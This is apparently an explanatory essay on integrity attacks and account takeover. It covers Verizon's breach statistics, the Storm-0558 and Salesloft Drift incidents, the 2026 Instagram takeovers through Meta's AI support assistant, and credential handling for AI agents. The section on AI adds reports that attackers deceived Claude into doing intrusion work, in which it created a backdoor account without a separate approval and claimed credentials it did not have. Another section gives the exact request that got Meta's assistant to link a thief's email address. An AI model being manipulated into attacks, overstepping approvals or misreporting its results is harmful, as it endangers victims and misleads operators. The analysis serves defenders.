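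Integrity attacks outnumber outages in these figures, but Verizon sorts incidents with a coding scheme called VERIS, which counts many things under integrity besides altered data. For example, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *attribute.integrity.variety.Software installation* covers installing software or modifying code, and its *attribute.integrity.variety.Misrepresentation* covers posing as the legitimate owner of an account. Its *attribute.integrity.variety.Register MFA device* covers adding an attacker's device to an account as its second factor, much like the phone that exposed the SolarWinds intruders at FireEye.

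The scheme also counts an attacker changing a person's behaviour as an integrity violation. When an employee clicks a link in a deceptive email, Verizon codes this as "Alter behavior". Verizon's *2022 Data Breach Investigations Report* named this and malware installation as the two main kinds of integrity violation in its data.

Suppose a thief tricks one of the bakery's employees into opening an attachment, which installs malware that copies the customer list. Verizon would record both the deception and the malware as harm to integrity, although every figure in the bakery's books is still correct. The malware fits the usual definition of an integrity attack because it is an unauthorised change to the bakery's software. Deceiving the employee fits only if it leads to such a change. Verizon's 2026 chapter on the three properties gives no separate share for altered records. Malware appeared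 in 63% of breaches that year, so it probably accounts for much of the 64%, though the two percentages are shares of different totals.

Other counting rules have the opposite effect and leave integrity attacks out. Ransomware makes an unauthorised change to a victim's files by encrypting them so that they are unreadable until the victim pays, but Verizon codes this as a loss of availability. Verizon also reserves the word "breach" for incidents in which data is disclosed, so an intruder who altered a thousand bank balances but copied nothing would not cause a breach. Many of the report's best-known percentages cover only breaches.

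Verizon generally records one incident for each victim, so an attack on a widely used supplier can count thousands of times, while Bybit's loss of $1.5 billion would count once. In the 2022 edition, the SolarWinds attack alone raised the share of complex intrusions that came through a business partner from under 1% to 60%. The 64% figure therefore supports the claim that attackers usually change something in the systems they enter, but we cannot use it to estimate how often they falsify information that people rely on.

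### Why victims and the public hear less about them

One explanation for the low profile of integrity attacks is that disclosure laws focus on personal data, which was not the main concern in any of the six cases. Verizon's *VERIS Attributes*, a chapter of its 2024 report, attributes the prominence of personal data partly to regulations that require companies to notify customers when such data leak. American state laws mostly apply when someone acquires personal data without permission. The European Union's data protection law also counts unauthorised alteration as a breach, but only when it affects personal data.

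This explanation is weaker than it used to be, because since 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to disclose any serious cyber incident, including harm to integrity. But newer rules can still have gaps. Verizon's 2026 report describes an Australian law, in force since May 2025, that requires larger businesses to report a ransom payment within 72 hours. A company that finds false entries in its ledger but receives no ransom demand has nothing to report under that law.

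Victims also choose to keep quiet. Bangladesh Bank did not tell the finance ministry about the theft for about a month, and its governor resigned soon after the news came out. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) refers to a "culture of secrecy" around incidents. But victims keep quiet about stolen data too, so secrecy alone cannot explain why integrity gets less attention.

Banerjee takes the argument further, suggesting that the most successful sabotage operations may be the ones nobody hears about, because victims are reluctant to publicise them and attackers have no reason to. This is plausible, and Stuxnet did run for a year or more before an outsider noticed it. But known cases would also be scarce if successful sabotage were rare. Banerjee is unsure, and says only that survivorship bias may explain the shortage of examples.

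A better reason for the difference is that extortionists have to announce themselves. In Verizon's 2022 data, more than half of breaches came to light because the attacker disclosed them, usually through a ransom note or an advertisement for the stolen data. Someone who quietly alters a record makes no such disclosure, so victims must find the change on their own.

Detecting an integrity attack usually requires a clean copy for comparison, and the six cases suggest that this requirement is the most important difficulty. Sunspot restored SolarWinds' source code after every build. Stuxnet showed engineers the original program. The thieves at Bangladesh Bank targeted both the database and the paper printouts, and Bybit's thieves restored the website. In the XZ case, a clean copy was always public, but hardly anyone compared the release archive with it. According to Cox's article, quoted in Tanglao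 (2023), "approximately no one checks" whether the distributed binaries match the source, even for Linux.

The last explanation is that theft and extortion pay better for the effort. Pescatore thought that attacks that profited from modifying data were harder to launch and therefore less common, though extremely damaging when they happened. A ransomware gang doesn't need to understand its victim's business or find a buyer for the files, because the victim pays for them. To profit from a false record, a thief has to know which record matters, who relies on it and how to get the money out. The thieves at Bangladesh Bank spent about a year on this, and Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining Collin's trust.

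Verizon's 2026 report found that 69% of ransomware victims refused to pay in 2025, up from 65% the year before, and that the typical payment had fallen for two years. If extortion becomes less profitable, some criminals may find it worth learning how their victims move money. Extortion can also involve integrity attacks. Verizon's 2013 report, which its 2022 edition quotes, described extortionists who altered companies' backup systems so that backups ran every night but saved nothing. The victims discovered this only when they needed the backups.

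### The forecast of 2015

In 2015, James Clapper, then the US Director of National Intelligence, predicted that integrity attacks would become more prominent. His office's annual threat assessment noted that public discussion had focused on confidentiality and availability. It said that future operations might change information instead of deleting it or blocking access to it (quoted in Schneier, *Threats to Information Integrity*, March 2015). Officials, executives and investors would then make worse decisions because they could not trust what they read. Just Security, a law and policy site, saw the passage as an attempt to shift the public debate.

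Clapper repeated the warning to a House committee in September. According to SecurityWeek, he said the next step would be "the manipulation and deletion of data". This was broader than his written version, which had classed deletion as an attack on availability. Defense One (2015) reported that the country's top spies worried more about manipulated data than stolen data, and Bloomberg (2015) emphasised the danger to financial markets.

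Stuxnet had shown operators false readings before Clapper made this prediction. The thieves were already inside Bangladesh Bank's network when he testified, and their forged orders reached New York five months later.

Whether later events support Clapper's claim depends on which version of it we test. Deletion did cause enormous damage. In 2017, Russian military hackers put destructive software called NotPetya into an update for a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread worldwide and made companies' computers unusable, and a White House official estimated the cost at $10 billion. The altered update was an integrity attack, but most of the harm came from lost availability. The SolarWinds intruders also altered software, but they did it to spy.

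There is less evidence for the written forecast that false information would mislead people who make important decisions. The altered vaccine documents from the European Medicines Agency fit it well, because the hackers' changes could have undermined trust in vaccines. The takeover of the SEC's X account in January 2024 also fits. The hacker falsely announced the approval of new bitcoin funds, and the price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 once the agency corrected the post. Both incidents were attempts to exploit trust, but neither caused lasting disruption on the scale Clapper described. So far, attackers seem to have altered data and software mainly to steal, spy or destroy, and less often to deceive governments or markets.

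The later cases suggest that protecting information takes more than the strong cryptography Schneier called for in response to the warning in 2015. SolarWinds' signature was valid, the orders from Bangladesh Bank passed SWIFT's authentication, and Bybit's signers used their own keys. In each case, attackers had falsified the message or deceived the signer before cryptography protected the message.

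### Was payment fraud an integrity attack all along?

Arguably, integrity attacks are neither rare nor neglected. Changing the bank details on an invoice is an integrity attack, and criminals do it constantly. Clark and Wilson also designed their model to prevent fraud. On this view, security specialists overlooked integrity only because accountants and fraud departments were dealing with it under another name.

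In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier or an executive and persuades an employee to send money to the wrong account. The FBI's complaint centre recorded about 21,400 cases in the United States in 2024, with losses of about $2.8 billion, nearly twice what Bybit lost. These figures include only the cases that victims reported.

Some of these frauds involve no unauthorised change to data. Verizon's 2022 report found that 41% of cases involved deceptive emails, and about 25% more involved credentials stolen from the victim organisation. Many of the rest needed no break-in at the victim. If a criminal writes to the bakery with a convincing story and the owner enters a new account number for the flour supplier, integrity has failed only in the broader sense, as it does when she mistypes the number. Even without these cases, payment fraud is common enough to refute any claim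 that integrity attacks hardly ever happen.

It is also easier to detect than most of the attacks described here. The flour supplier will eventually complain that the bakery hasn't paid, which will lead someone to check the account number. Speed then matters a great deal for recovering the money. Verizon reports that when the FBI's recovery team worked with the receiving bank, half of the American cases had at least 93% of the money recovered or frozen. An altered safety limit, medical record or line of software may not prompt any such complaint. Fraud statistics therefore show that integrity attacks are common, but not how many of these other changes remain undiscovered.

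## How does taking over an account become an integrity attack?

Much payment fraud, like several of the attacks described above, depends on using someone else's account. In an account takeover, an outsider gains control of an account and can act as its owner. If the outsider only reads the owner's mail, the takeover harms confidentiality. It becomes an integrity attack when the outsider changes something, such as a payment or the account's settings.

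Attackers can get into an account by stealing an existing credential, forging a new one that the service will accept, or altering the account record so that the service treats them as an authorised user.

### Stealing a credential

Attackers can take over an account by stealing its password, but many prefer to steal something that lets them skip the login. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* describes attackers who get past multi-factor authentication by tricking people into giving up session cookies, the strings that keep a browser logged in.

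In 2021, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen token to enter Microsoft's network as an employee. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US public-private panel, gives Microsoft's account of the theft in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft believes the group had infected the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft bought in 2020. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials that worked on the infected device, and the group captured the engineer's token.

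Thieves can also target an application that holds tokens for many companies. Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, offers an AI chat agent called Drift. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, the service where they kept their customer records, through OAuth, a standard procedure for approving an application's access and giving it a token like the one the bakery's bookkeeping program received.

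In August 2025, thieves stole the tokens that customers had granted to Drift. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems between 8 and 18 August. They then searched the data for more credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud services. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The thieves got the tokens from the organisations' supplier, so they didn't have to trick anyone at the organisations themselves.

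Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, investigators confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

The theft mainly compromised confidentiality. The only unauthorised change Larsen and colleagues mention is that the thieves deleted the jobs that had run their searches, although the logs survived. But a key to Amazon's cloud may let its holder alter or delete whatever a company stores there, so the thieves could have used the credentials they found to attack the integrity of other systems.

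### Forging a credential

A stolen token normally gives access to one account, or to the part of it that one application can use, but a stolen signing key gives access to far more. A service signs the tokens it issues with a private key, and its servers accept a token if the signature is valid. Anyone who obtains the key can therefore forge a token for any user without knowing that user's password.

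Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, forged login tokens in 2023 with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft had begun publishing the active signing keys for consumer and business accounts in one place, and had not adequately updated the software tools that needed to tell them apart, so Exchange Online, its hosted business email service, accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the key and this flaw together gave the group full access to essentially any Exchange Online account.

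The key should also have been out of use by then. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but the company replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped that year after a major outage linked to the process. It had no automatic alert to tell staff how old the active keys were.

In May and June 2023 the group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and more than 500 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

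The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to detect unusual activity in a log of mailbox access. The department had this log only because it paid for a premium licence. Microsoft at first assumed that the group had used stolen credentials or infected devices. This was reasonable because a forged token makes the intruder look like a valid user.

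Victims could not have ended the intrusion by changing their passwords, because the group was using forged tokens instead. Microsoft had to invalidate the signing key, which it did in late June. Almost immediately, the group turned to phishing (using deceptive messages to obtain credentials or access) to try to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests that its forged tokens no longer worked.

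The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how the group had obtained the key, despite pursuing 46 hypotheses. In September 2023, Microsoft publicly said the most probable source was a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. By November it had told the Board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the public statement until the following March.

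Whether this was an integrity attack depends on whether we look at the tokens or at the harm to the victims. The tokens were forged. They had not come from Microsoft's identity system, so source integrity, in Shirey's terms, had failed. But the group used them to read mail, so the harm to the victims was to confidentiality. The group could presumably have used the same access to send or delete messages.

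### Changing the account record

The third route is an integrity attack even if the intruder never touches the owner's other data. Suppose an intruder learns the password to the bakery owner's email account and gets in for one afternoon. In the settings, the intruder adds a recovery address, a phone that can provide the second factor, and an application the intruder controls. That evening the owner notices a strange login and changes her password.

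| What the intruder added | How it can help after the password change |
|---|---|
| Recovery address | The intruder requests a password reset, and the service sends the link to this address |
| Second-factor device | The intruder uses it to pass the second check after resetting the password |
| Approved application | The application goes on reading or sending mail with its own token |

The new password replaces only one entry in the account record, so any false entries the intruder added remain. The service cannot easily identify these entries, because the intruder was logged in as the owner when adding them. As with O'Hara's file, someone who can change the list of authorised people can regain access later.

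Some services end every session or cancel some applications' tokens when a password changes, and some require extra checks before a reset. But an approved application often has a refresh token, a longer-lived string that it exchanges for new access tokens, so it may keep working for months without anyone logging in. After the Drift theft, Larsen and colleagues listed revoking tokens and resetting passwords as separate steps. The bakery's owner also has to check each entry in her settings and remove what she doesn't recognise. If her bank sends reset links to this mailbox, she needs to check the bank account too.

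An intruder usually needs a stolen or forged credential to make the first change, although some persuade a company's support staff or support chatbot to make it for them. Attackers therefore often use the third route to turn brief access into lasting access. Unlike a copied token, however, an added phone appears in the account's settings, where someone may question it, as FireEye's staff did.

### How many breaches involve stolen credentials?

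Stolen credentials now start fewer breaches than software flaws do. In Verizon's 2026 report, which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, attackers first got in by abusing credentials in 13% of breaches and by exploiting flaws in 31% (Underhill, 2026, *2026 Verizon DBIR*). The credential figure was 22% a year earlier, according to Passwork, which sells a password manager. Credentials had ranked first throughout the report's 19-year history until this edition, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

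Part of the fall comes from a change in how Verizon counts. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026) explains that Verizon now has a separate count for pretexting, in which an attacker deceives someone with an invented story.

The 13% also covers only the first known step of a breach. When Verizon counts credential abuse at any point in a breach, the share rises to 39%, still the highest of any method according to Descope, which sells login software. For example, an intruder may enter through a flaw in a web server, find a stored key there and use it to reach the customer database. The 39% is the better figure for deciding how well to protect credentials, because a stolen key does the same damage whether the intruder uses it at the first step or a later one.

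Neither percentage shows how often a takeover leads to altered data. The first-step figures leave out breaches that began with an employee's error or misuse. More importantly, both percentages cover only breaches, and Verizon's definition of a breach, as quoted by ASIS International, requires a confirmed disclosure of data. They can therefore leave out cases where a thief uses a stolen password to redirect a payment. Large thefts from suppliers can also distort both percentages. The Drift thefts fall within the period and could have added hundreds of cases if each victim was counted as a separate incident.

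### What AI adds for the attacker

Verizon (2026) acknowledged that its data predate the latest advances in AI models. Newer evidence comes mainly from AI companies and security firms that have investigated particular attacks. These companies see only part of what attackers do, and most sell AI or security products.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions and estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

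Human operators chose the targets. Because Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, they deceived it by claiming to work for legitimate security firms running defensive tests. They also approved moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, using stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. Between those approvals, Claude collected credentials, worked out which systems each one would open, and sorted stolen data by its value to the group. In one example, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human operator for five to twenty minutes.

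During those hours Claude also created a new user account as a backdoor. This was an unauthorised change to the victim's account records, and the new account could have provided access even after the stolen credential used to create it stopped working. In Anthropic's outline of the work, the operator reviewed the results only afterwards, when deciding what data to take. The outline includes no separate approval for this account, though a person may have approved of backdoor accounts in general.

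Anthropic calls the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". This fairly describes the hours worked, but it fits the decisions less well, since people still made the most important ones. Claude also slowed the group down by sometimes claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

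People did less of the work in a criminal campaign from the second quarter of 2026, which Google made public on 8 September. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a team of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents scanned for weaknesses, collected credentials and dealt with technical problems without an operator. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* opens by attributing the first break-in to the agents too, but its fuller description, like SiliconANGLE's, attributes it to the attacker.

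The attacker planned, built and ran the operation in less than six hours, and it compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. Google's researchers thought the campaign was significant for how quickly and independently the agents had combined existing hacking techniques, CyberInsider reports. SpyCloud, which sells protection against stolen credentials, draws a similar conclusion from Verizon's data, where 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for gaining access were related to phishing.

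Google's researchers also found a separate AI-run system that could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets. This helps criminals because a large collection of secrets has little value until someone knows which ones still work and what they give access to. Some were credentials for AI services, which are now worth stealing in their own right. SiliconANGLE reports that in April 2026 an attacker used an exposed access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, to set up powerful computers at the victim's expense.

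In September, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, but ten weeks later it reported one. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that studied newly published software fixes, worked out which flaws they corrected and exploited those flaws automatically. The stolen data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. Google's analysts believe that no human took part in any stage of the intrusion, although people built the system and had to supply keys for the AI services it used. The investigators also found scripts for guessing passwords and for planting hidden programs on victims' web servers. Planting these programs is an integrity attack on the server's software. Such tools are fast but leave many traces, so victims who look for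 them have a good chance of finding them.

AI might also make it easier to profit from false records. Attackers have used Claude to sort stolen data, which suggests that a model could help a thief find the records worth falsifying. But the campaigns that Anthropic and Google have described so far mostly collected secrets and data or broke into systems, and did not falsify records that people rely on.

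The more immediate effect is that victims have less time to respond. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens 12 days after the thefts began, and an operation that takes six hours could be over before anyone reads the first alert. Short-lived tokens would help, but not if the intruder has used those six hours to add a new account or recovery address.

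## What happens when an AI system can reset passwords?

An intruder usually has to get into an account before adding a recovery address to it. In the spring of 2026, thieves skipped that step on Instagram. They gave Meta's AI support assistant their own email address, and Meta's system sent password resets for other people's accounts to it.

### Why thieves target account recovery

Someone who has forgotten a password or lost a phone can't log in the usual way, so account recovery must accept some other evidence of ownership. That evidence becomes a second way into the account, and a strong password offers little protection if a stranger can replace it by passing an easier test.

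Stricter identity checks on password resets usually let in fewer strangers but turn away more real owners. Meta already had a reputation for turning owners away. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Policy Letter to Meta on Account Takeover* (2024) quotes a business owner who lost access to an Instagram account and never got a reply from Meta. New York's attorney general received 73 complaints about account takeovers on Meta's services in 2019, and more in later years.

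Meta began testing an AI support assistant on Facebook in December 2025. According to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), other improvements that year had raised the success rate for recovering hacked accounts by more than 30% in the US and Canada, but Meta gave no starting figure. Meta released the assistant widely on 19 March 2026. It could reset passwords and reply in under five seconds, and Meta's *Customer support* page also lists changing a user's contact information. Meta planned to bring most of these functions to Instagram later, but it had already begun offering the assistant to some people in the US and Canada who were locked out of Facebook or Instagram.

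### How the thieves got in

Hackers released a video of the method on the messaging service Telegram (Krebs on Security, 2026). A news report quoted in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) describes the last steps.

1. The thief connected through a VPN, a service that can make an internet connection appear to come from somewhere else, and chose a location near the account owner's home. This avoided Instagram's automatic checks for suspicious logins.
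2. The thief started a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant.
3. The thief gave the owner's user name and asked the assistant to link a new email address.
4. The assistant sent a code to the new address, and the thief copied it into the chat.
5. The assistant displayed a "Reset Password" button, and the thief chose a new password.

The hacker needed only a simple request. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reproduces the message, in which the hacker writes "Just link my new email address", gives the user name and the address, promises to send the code and says thank you.

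Entering the code in the fourth step proved only that the thief could read their own email. The thief used a VPN to get past the only check related to the owner.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, 44 days later. The flaw may be older. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) cites Telegram messages, reviewed by 404 Media, that date it to several months before June.

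On 31 May the instructions spread through several Telegram channels. That weekend, hackers posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the White House account but disputed that the hackers had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Other hackers wanted short user names, which collectors buy. The hackers claimed that the names they took were worth more than half a million dollars.

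Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, states that the company disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made users of affected accounts authenticate again. A spokesman said on 1 June that Meta had fixed the problem. The next day more users reported losing access, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. These reports and claims are not strong evidence that it did, because Meta's new checks would also have locked people out and some of the hackers were still advertising stolen names.

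Maine's listing gives 20,225 people affected. This is more likely a maximum, although *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) treats it as a minimum. Meta told Nebraska that its count of 37 users there was an upper bound, because the real owners may have made some of the logins, and it presumably counted the national total the same way. However, the Nebraska count leaves out accounts where a thief reset the password but could not log in, so there could have been more unauthorised password changes than takeovers. Meta listed the personal data that intruders could have seen, such as private messages and dates of birth, but gave no figure for accounts that they defaced or sold.

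### Did two-factor authentication stop the attack?

Early reports disagreed about how the attackers got past two-factor authentication, the common form of multi-factor authentication that requires two proofs of identity. Quartz (2026) reported that the flaw let them bypass it, while Tangermann wrote that changing the email address let them complete it.

Two-factor authentication almost certainly stopped the thieves from logging in. Meta told Nebraska that a thief who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who released the video also said their method had failed against every account that used it. They had no obvious reason to understate what they could do. The early reports may have confused the password-reset code sent to the thief's address with the separate code that Instagram asks for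 at login.

Unlike a thief with a stolen session token, the Instagram thieves still had to log in, and they had only a new password. Even if an account's other protections kept them out, the reset would still have been an unauthorised change, and the owner's old password would no longer have worked.

### Would an ordinary web form have failed too?

Meta says the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blames a bug in a separate code path, which failed to check that the address in the request matched the one on the account. The system should have rejected a new address, but it sent the reset link there instead.

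Schneier thinks this misses the real problem. Meta may have blocked one tactic, he writes, but many others "cannot be blocked as a class", and chatbots based on language models are not trustworthy enough for this work. Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", thought the attack barely counted as one. He advised against connecting a support bot to a system in a way that lets a single request take over an account.

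If Meta had used a plain web page that asked for a user name and an email address, and sent a reset link to whatever address the visitor typed, anyone could have taken over any account that lacked a second factor. With no language model to persuade, a thief could have attacked the page faster, using a simple script. So the missing check on the email address was enough to cause the takeovers without any AI.

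If Meta had kept the chatbot but made the server check the email address, a thief might still have persuaded the chatbot to request a reset to the wrong one. The server would have rejected that request, however good the thief's story was. A fixed rule outside the model can block a whole class of tactics, at least when the rule covers the decision completely. The evidence supports Meta's account of the immediate cause.

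The assistant's design may still have been flawed. An ordinary reset form asks for a user name and sends the link to the address already on file, so a stranger can't enter a new one. Meta's tool accepted an address from someone who had not logged in, and relied on one check elsewhere to make this safe. Meta also describes disabling the tool as "removing the vulnerable code path from production", which suggests that the tool and the vulnerable code were closely connected. Testers could have found the fault by requesting a reset link to an address not registered to the account.

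Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* agrees that a better model would not have helped. It recommends that the server identify the person from their login session and check that they own the account before changing anything. This would work well for someone who is logged in and wants to change an address, but people ask for account recovery because they can't log in, so they have no session to check.

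Meta plans to compare the address with existing account information before any reset, but this fix has a similar limit. Suppose the bakery's owner can no longer open the mailbox she used when she joined Instagram. The check will reject her current address because it doesn't match the account, and she will still be locked out. If a thief has already replaced the address on her account, the check may accept the thief's address and reject hers. Owners in these situations need support most, because an ordinary reset form can't help them.

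Someone or something then has to weigh other evidence, such as a familiar device or the selfie video that Meta accepts as proof of identity in some cases. Schneier's objection is much stronger here, because if a language model judges the evidence, a thief can try one story after another until the model accepts one. We can learn little from the Instagram attacks about how often that would work, because the thieves didn't have to try it.

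### Deceiving people instead

Thieves have long used similar methods on human staff. In July 2020, a 17-year-old and several accomplices took over well-known Twitter accounts, including those of Barack Obama and Elon Musk. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated because the victims included cryptocurrency companies it regulates.

The regulator found that the hackers phoned Twitter employees and posed as the company's IT help desk. They offered to fix a VPN problem, which was believable because many staff had started working from home and often had such problems. They sent the employees to a copy of Twitter's login page. As an employee typed a password into the copy, the hackers entered it on the real page, which sent the employee a request to confirm the login. Some employees confirmed it.

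The Twitter hackers first got into the account of an employee who could not use the tools for managing customers' accounts. They used that account to learn how Twitter's systems worked, then went after employees who could use the tools. Twitter said they targeted 130 accounts and posted from 45 of them. The posts promised to double any bitcoin people sent, and brought in about $118,000. The hackers had also taken short user names to sell, as the Instagram thieves did six years later.

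Other callers ask the help desk for a reset directly. Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that a hacker had done this in 2023. It said staff at Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, reset passwords and second factors without checking who was calling. Clorox put its losses at $380 million. Cognizant replied that it had been responsible only for a narrow help-desk service, which it had performed reasonably. If Clorox is right, the human staff made much the same mistake as Meta's system, because they had a procedure for checking identity and did not follow it.

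The Next Web's claim that a human agent would have verified the Instagram thieves' identity is too confident. Stack Overflow argues more carefully that companies often rely on an employee's judgement to catch requests that the software would allow. An employee who saw a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email might have refused. But Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that human support staff and AI bots can both be persuaded.

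### What changes when the support agent is software

The clearest difference is scale. Twitter's hackers had to telephone employees and keep each one talking, while Meta's assistant was available all day and replied in seconds. If the thieves took all 20,225 accounts, they averaged about 460 a day over 44 days. The comparison with Twitter's 130 accounts is not entirely fair, because the Twitter hackers revealed themselves within hours by posting from famous accounts. Even so, many call-centre employees would have had to make mistakes for thieves to take as many accounts as they did through Meta's assistant.

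Software is also more consistent than help-desk employees. A caller who fools one employee may fail with the next, so the method is hard to pass on. The Instagram thieves could publish instructions because the same missing check affected every request. A correct check would also have applied to every request, and neither a tired employee nor a caller in a hurry could have made the server skip it. A language model's replies can vary between conversations, which is a good reason to put the check in ordinary code.

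Human staff have an advantage because some may become suspicious and report an attack, even if most miss the signs. Some of the Twitter employees who received the calls reported them to the company's fraud team, although at least one believed the hackers. If each false request to a help desk has an independent 1% chance of making an employee report it, the chance of at least one report after 200 requests is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A chatbot that cannot raise an alarm will produce no reports, however many requests it receives.

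Programmers can write software that alerts staff to patterns no single employee would see. Each Instagram reset might have looked ordinary on its own, but a program that counted resets sent to addresses not previously linked to the accounts could have alerted staff long before 31 May. Meta has not explained why it took 44 days to notice.

Once Meta noticed the attacks, it could stop them by turning off one tool, which is faster than retraining a call centre. But turning off the tool also removes the service for everyone who depends on it. Some people who had lost their accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to take the problem to a human.

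## How do AI agents hold credentials, and what does that change?

Meta's support assistant could reset passwords because Meta had connected it to the company's own account systems. An agent that pays the bakery's invoices has to use other companies' systems, so it needs credentials that the bank and the email provider will accept.

### Five ways to give an agent access

The bakery's owner can leave a key where the agent will find it, let the agent use a browser where she is already logged in, or approve its access through OAuth. She can also connect it to a tool server, a program that offers agents a set of actions and carries them out on other services. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. The agent can also have its own account.

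| Arrangement | Who can read the secret | Name in the service's log | How to withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in a file or environment variable | The agent and most programs run by the same user | The key's owner | Revoke the key, which also cuts off anything else that uses it |
| Logged-in browser | The browser, and any program that can read its files | The account's owner | End the session |
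| OAuth approval | Whoever runs the agent's software | The owner, and usually the application | Disconnect the application |
| MCP tool server | Whoever runs the server | Depends on the credential the server uses | Revoke the server's credential |
| The agent's own account | The system that runs the agent | The agent's account | Disable the account |

Programmers often keep keys in configuration files or in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes how coding agents inherit whatever keys they find on a developer's computer. Other programs can find these keys too. In 2025, malicious versions of the programming tool Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, and used the AI tools installed there to help search. An agent that can run commands can also print a key, which puts the key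 into the text that the model reads and may repeat elsewhere.

When an agent moves to a hosted platform, the platform holds its credentials. In 2024 Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and applications, disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored there. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) uses this case to show how such platforms concentrate many customers' credentials in one place.

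When an agent uses a logged-in browser, the model doesn't need to read the session string, because the browser attaches it to each request. But the session isn't restricted for the agent, which can do nearly everything the owner could do on that site. Some developers therefore offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent browses without the user's credentials, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This mode is safer, but the agent can't use it for tasks that require the user's account, such as paying an invoice.

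OAuth gives the owner finer control, since the token has a scope and she can disconnect one application without changing her password. The risk is that the company running the agent may hold tokens for many customers, as Drift did. Agents may also need access for longer than ordinary applications. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that they can keep working long after the user's last action, which makes refresh tokens more important.

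How an MCP server gets its credentials depends on how it runs. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server that exchanges messages directly with a program on the same computer should take them from the environment, as in the first arrangement. A remote server that requires authorisation should use OAuth and accept only tokens meant for it. To reach the bank, the server needs a separate token from the bank. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server to forward the token it received from the agent's software. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding could put the wrong identity in the bank's log.

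The log can be vague even when the server follows this rule. Some MCP servers connect many AI programs to another company's service under one fixed client ID, the label that identifies an application to that service. The service records the same application no matter which program made the request.

Permissions are often broader than the task requires. If an MCP server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the agent's software asks for every scope the server lists and leaves the user to decide. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes users of the GitHub server granting blanket access to their public and private code. The agency also found that many MCP servers omit authentication or keep only minimal logs, though it gives no counts. A new version of the protocol in July tightened some rules but left authorisation optional.

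Giving the agent its own account makes its actions easier to recognise. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, describes systems that check which program is requesting access, and on which machine, before issuing it a short-lived certificate. Another program on the same machine can't get that certificate just by requesting it. But the log may not show who gave the agent its instructions. If the bakery's owner and her cashier both use the agent, the bank will record the agent's name for both of them, and the cashier might get the agent to make a payment that the bank would not let the cashier make directly.

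### What the figures on leaked keys measure

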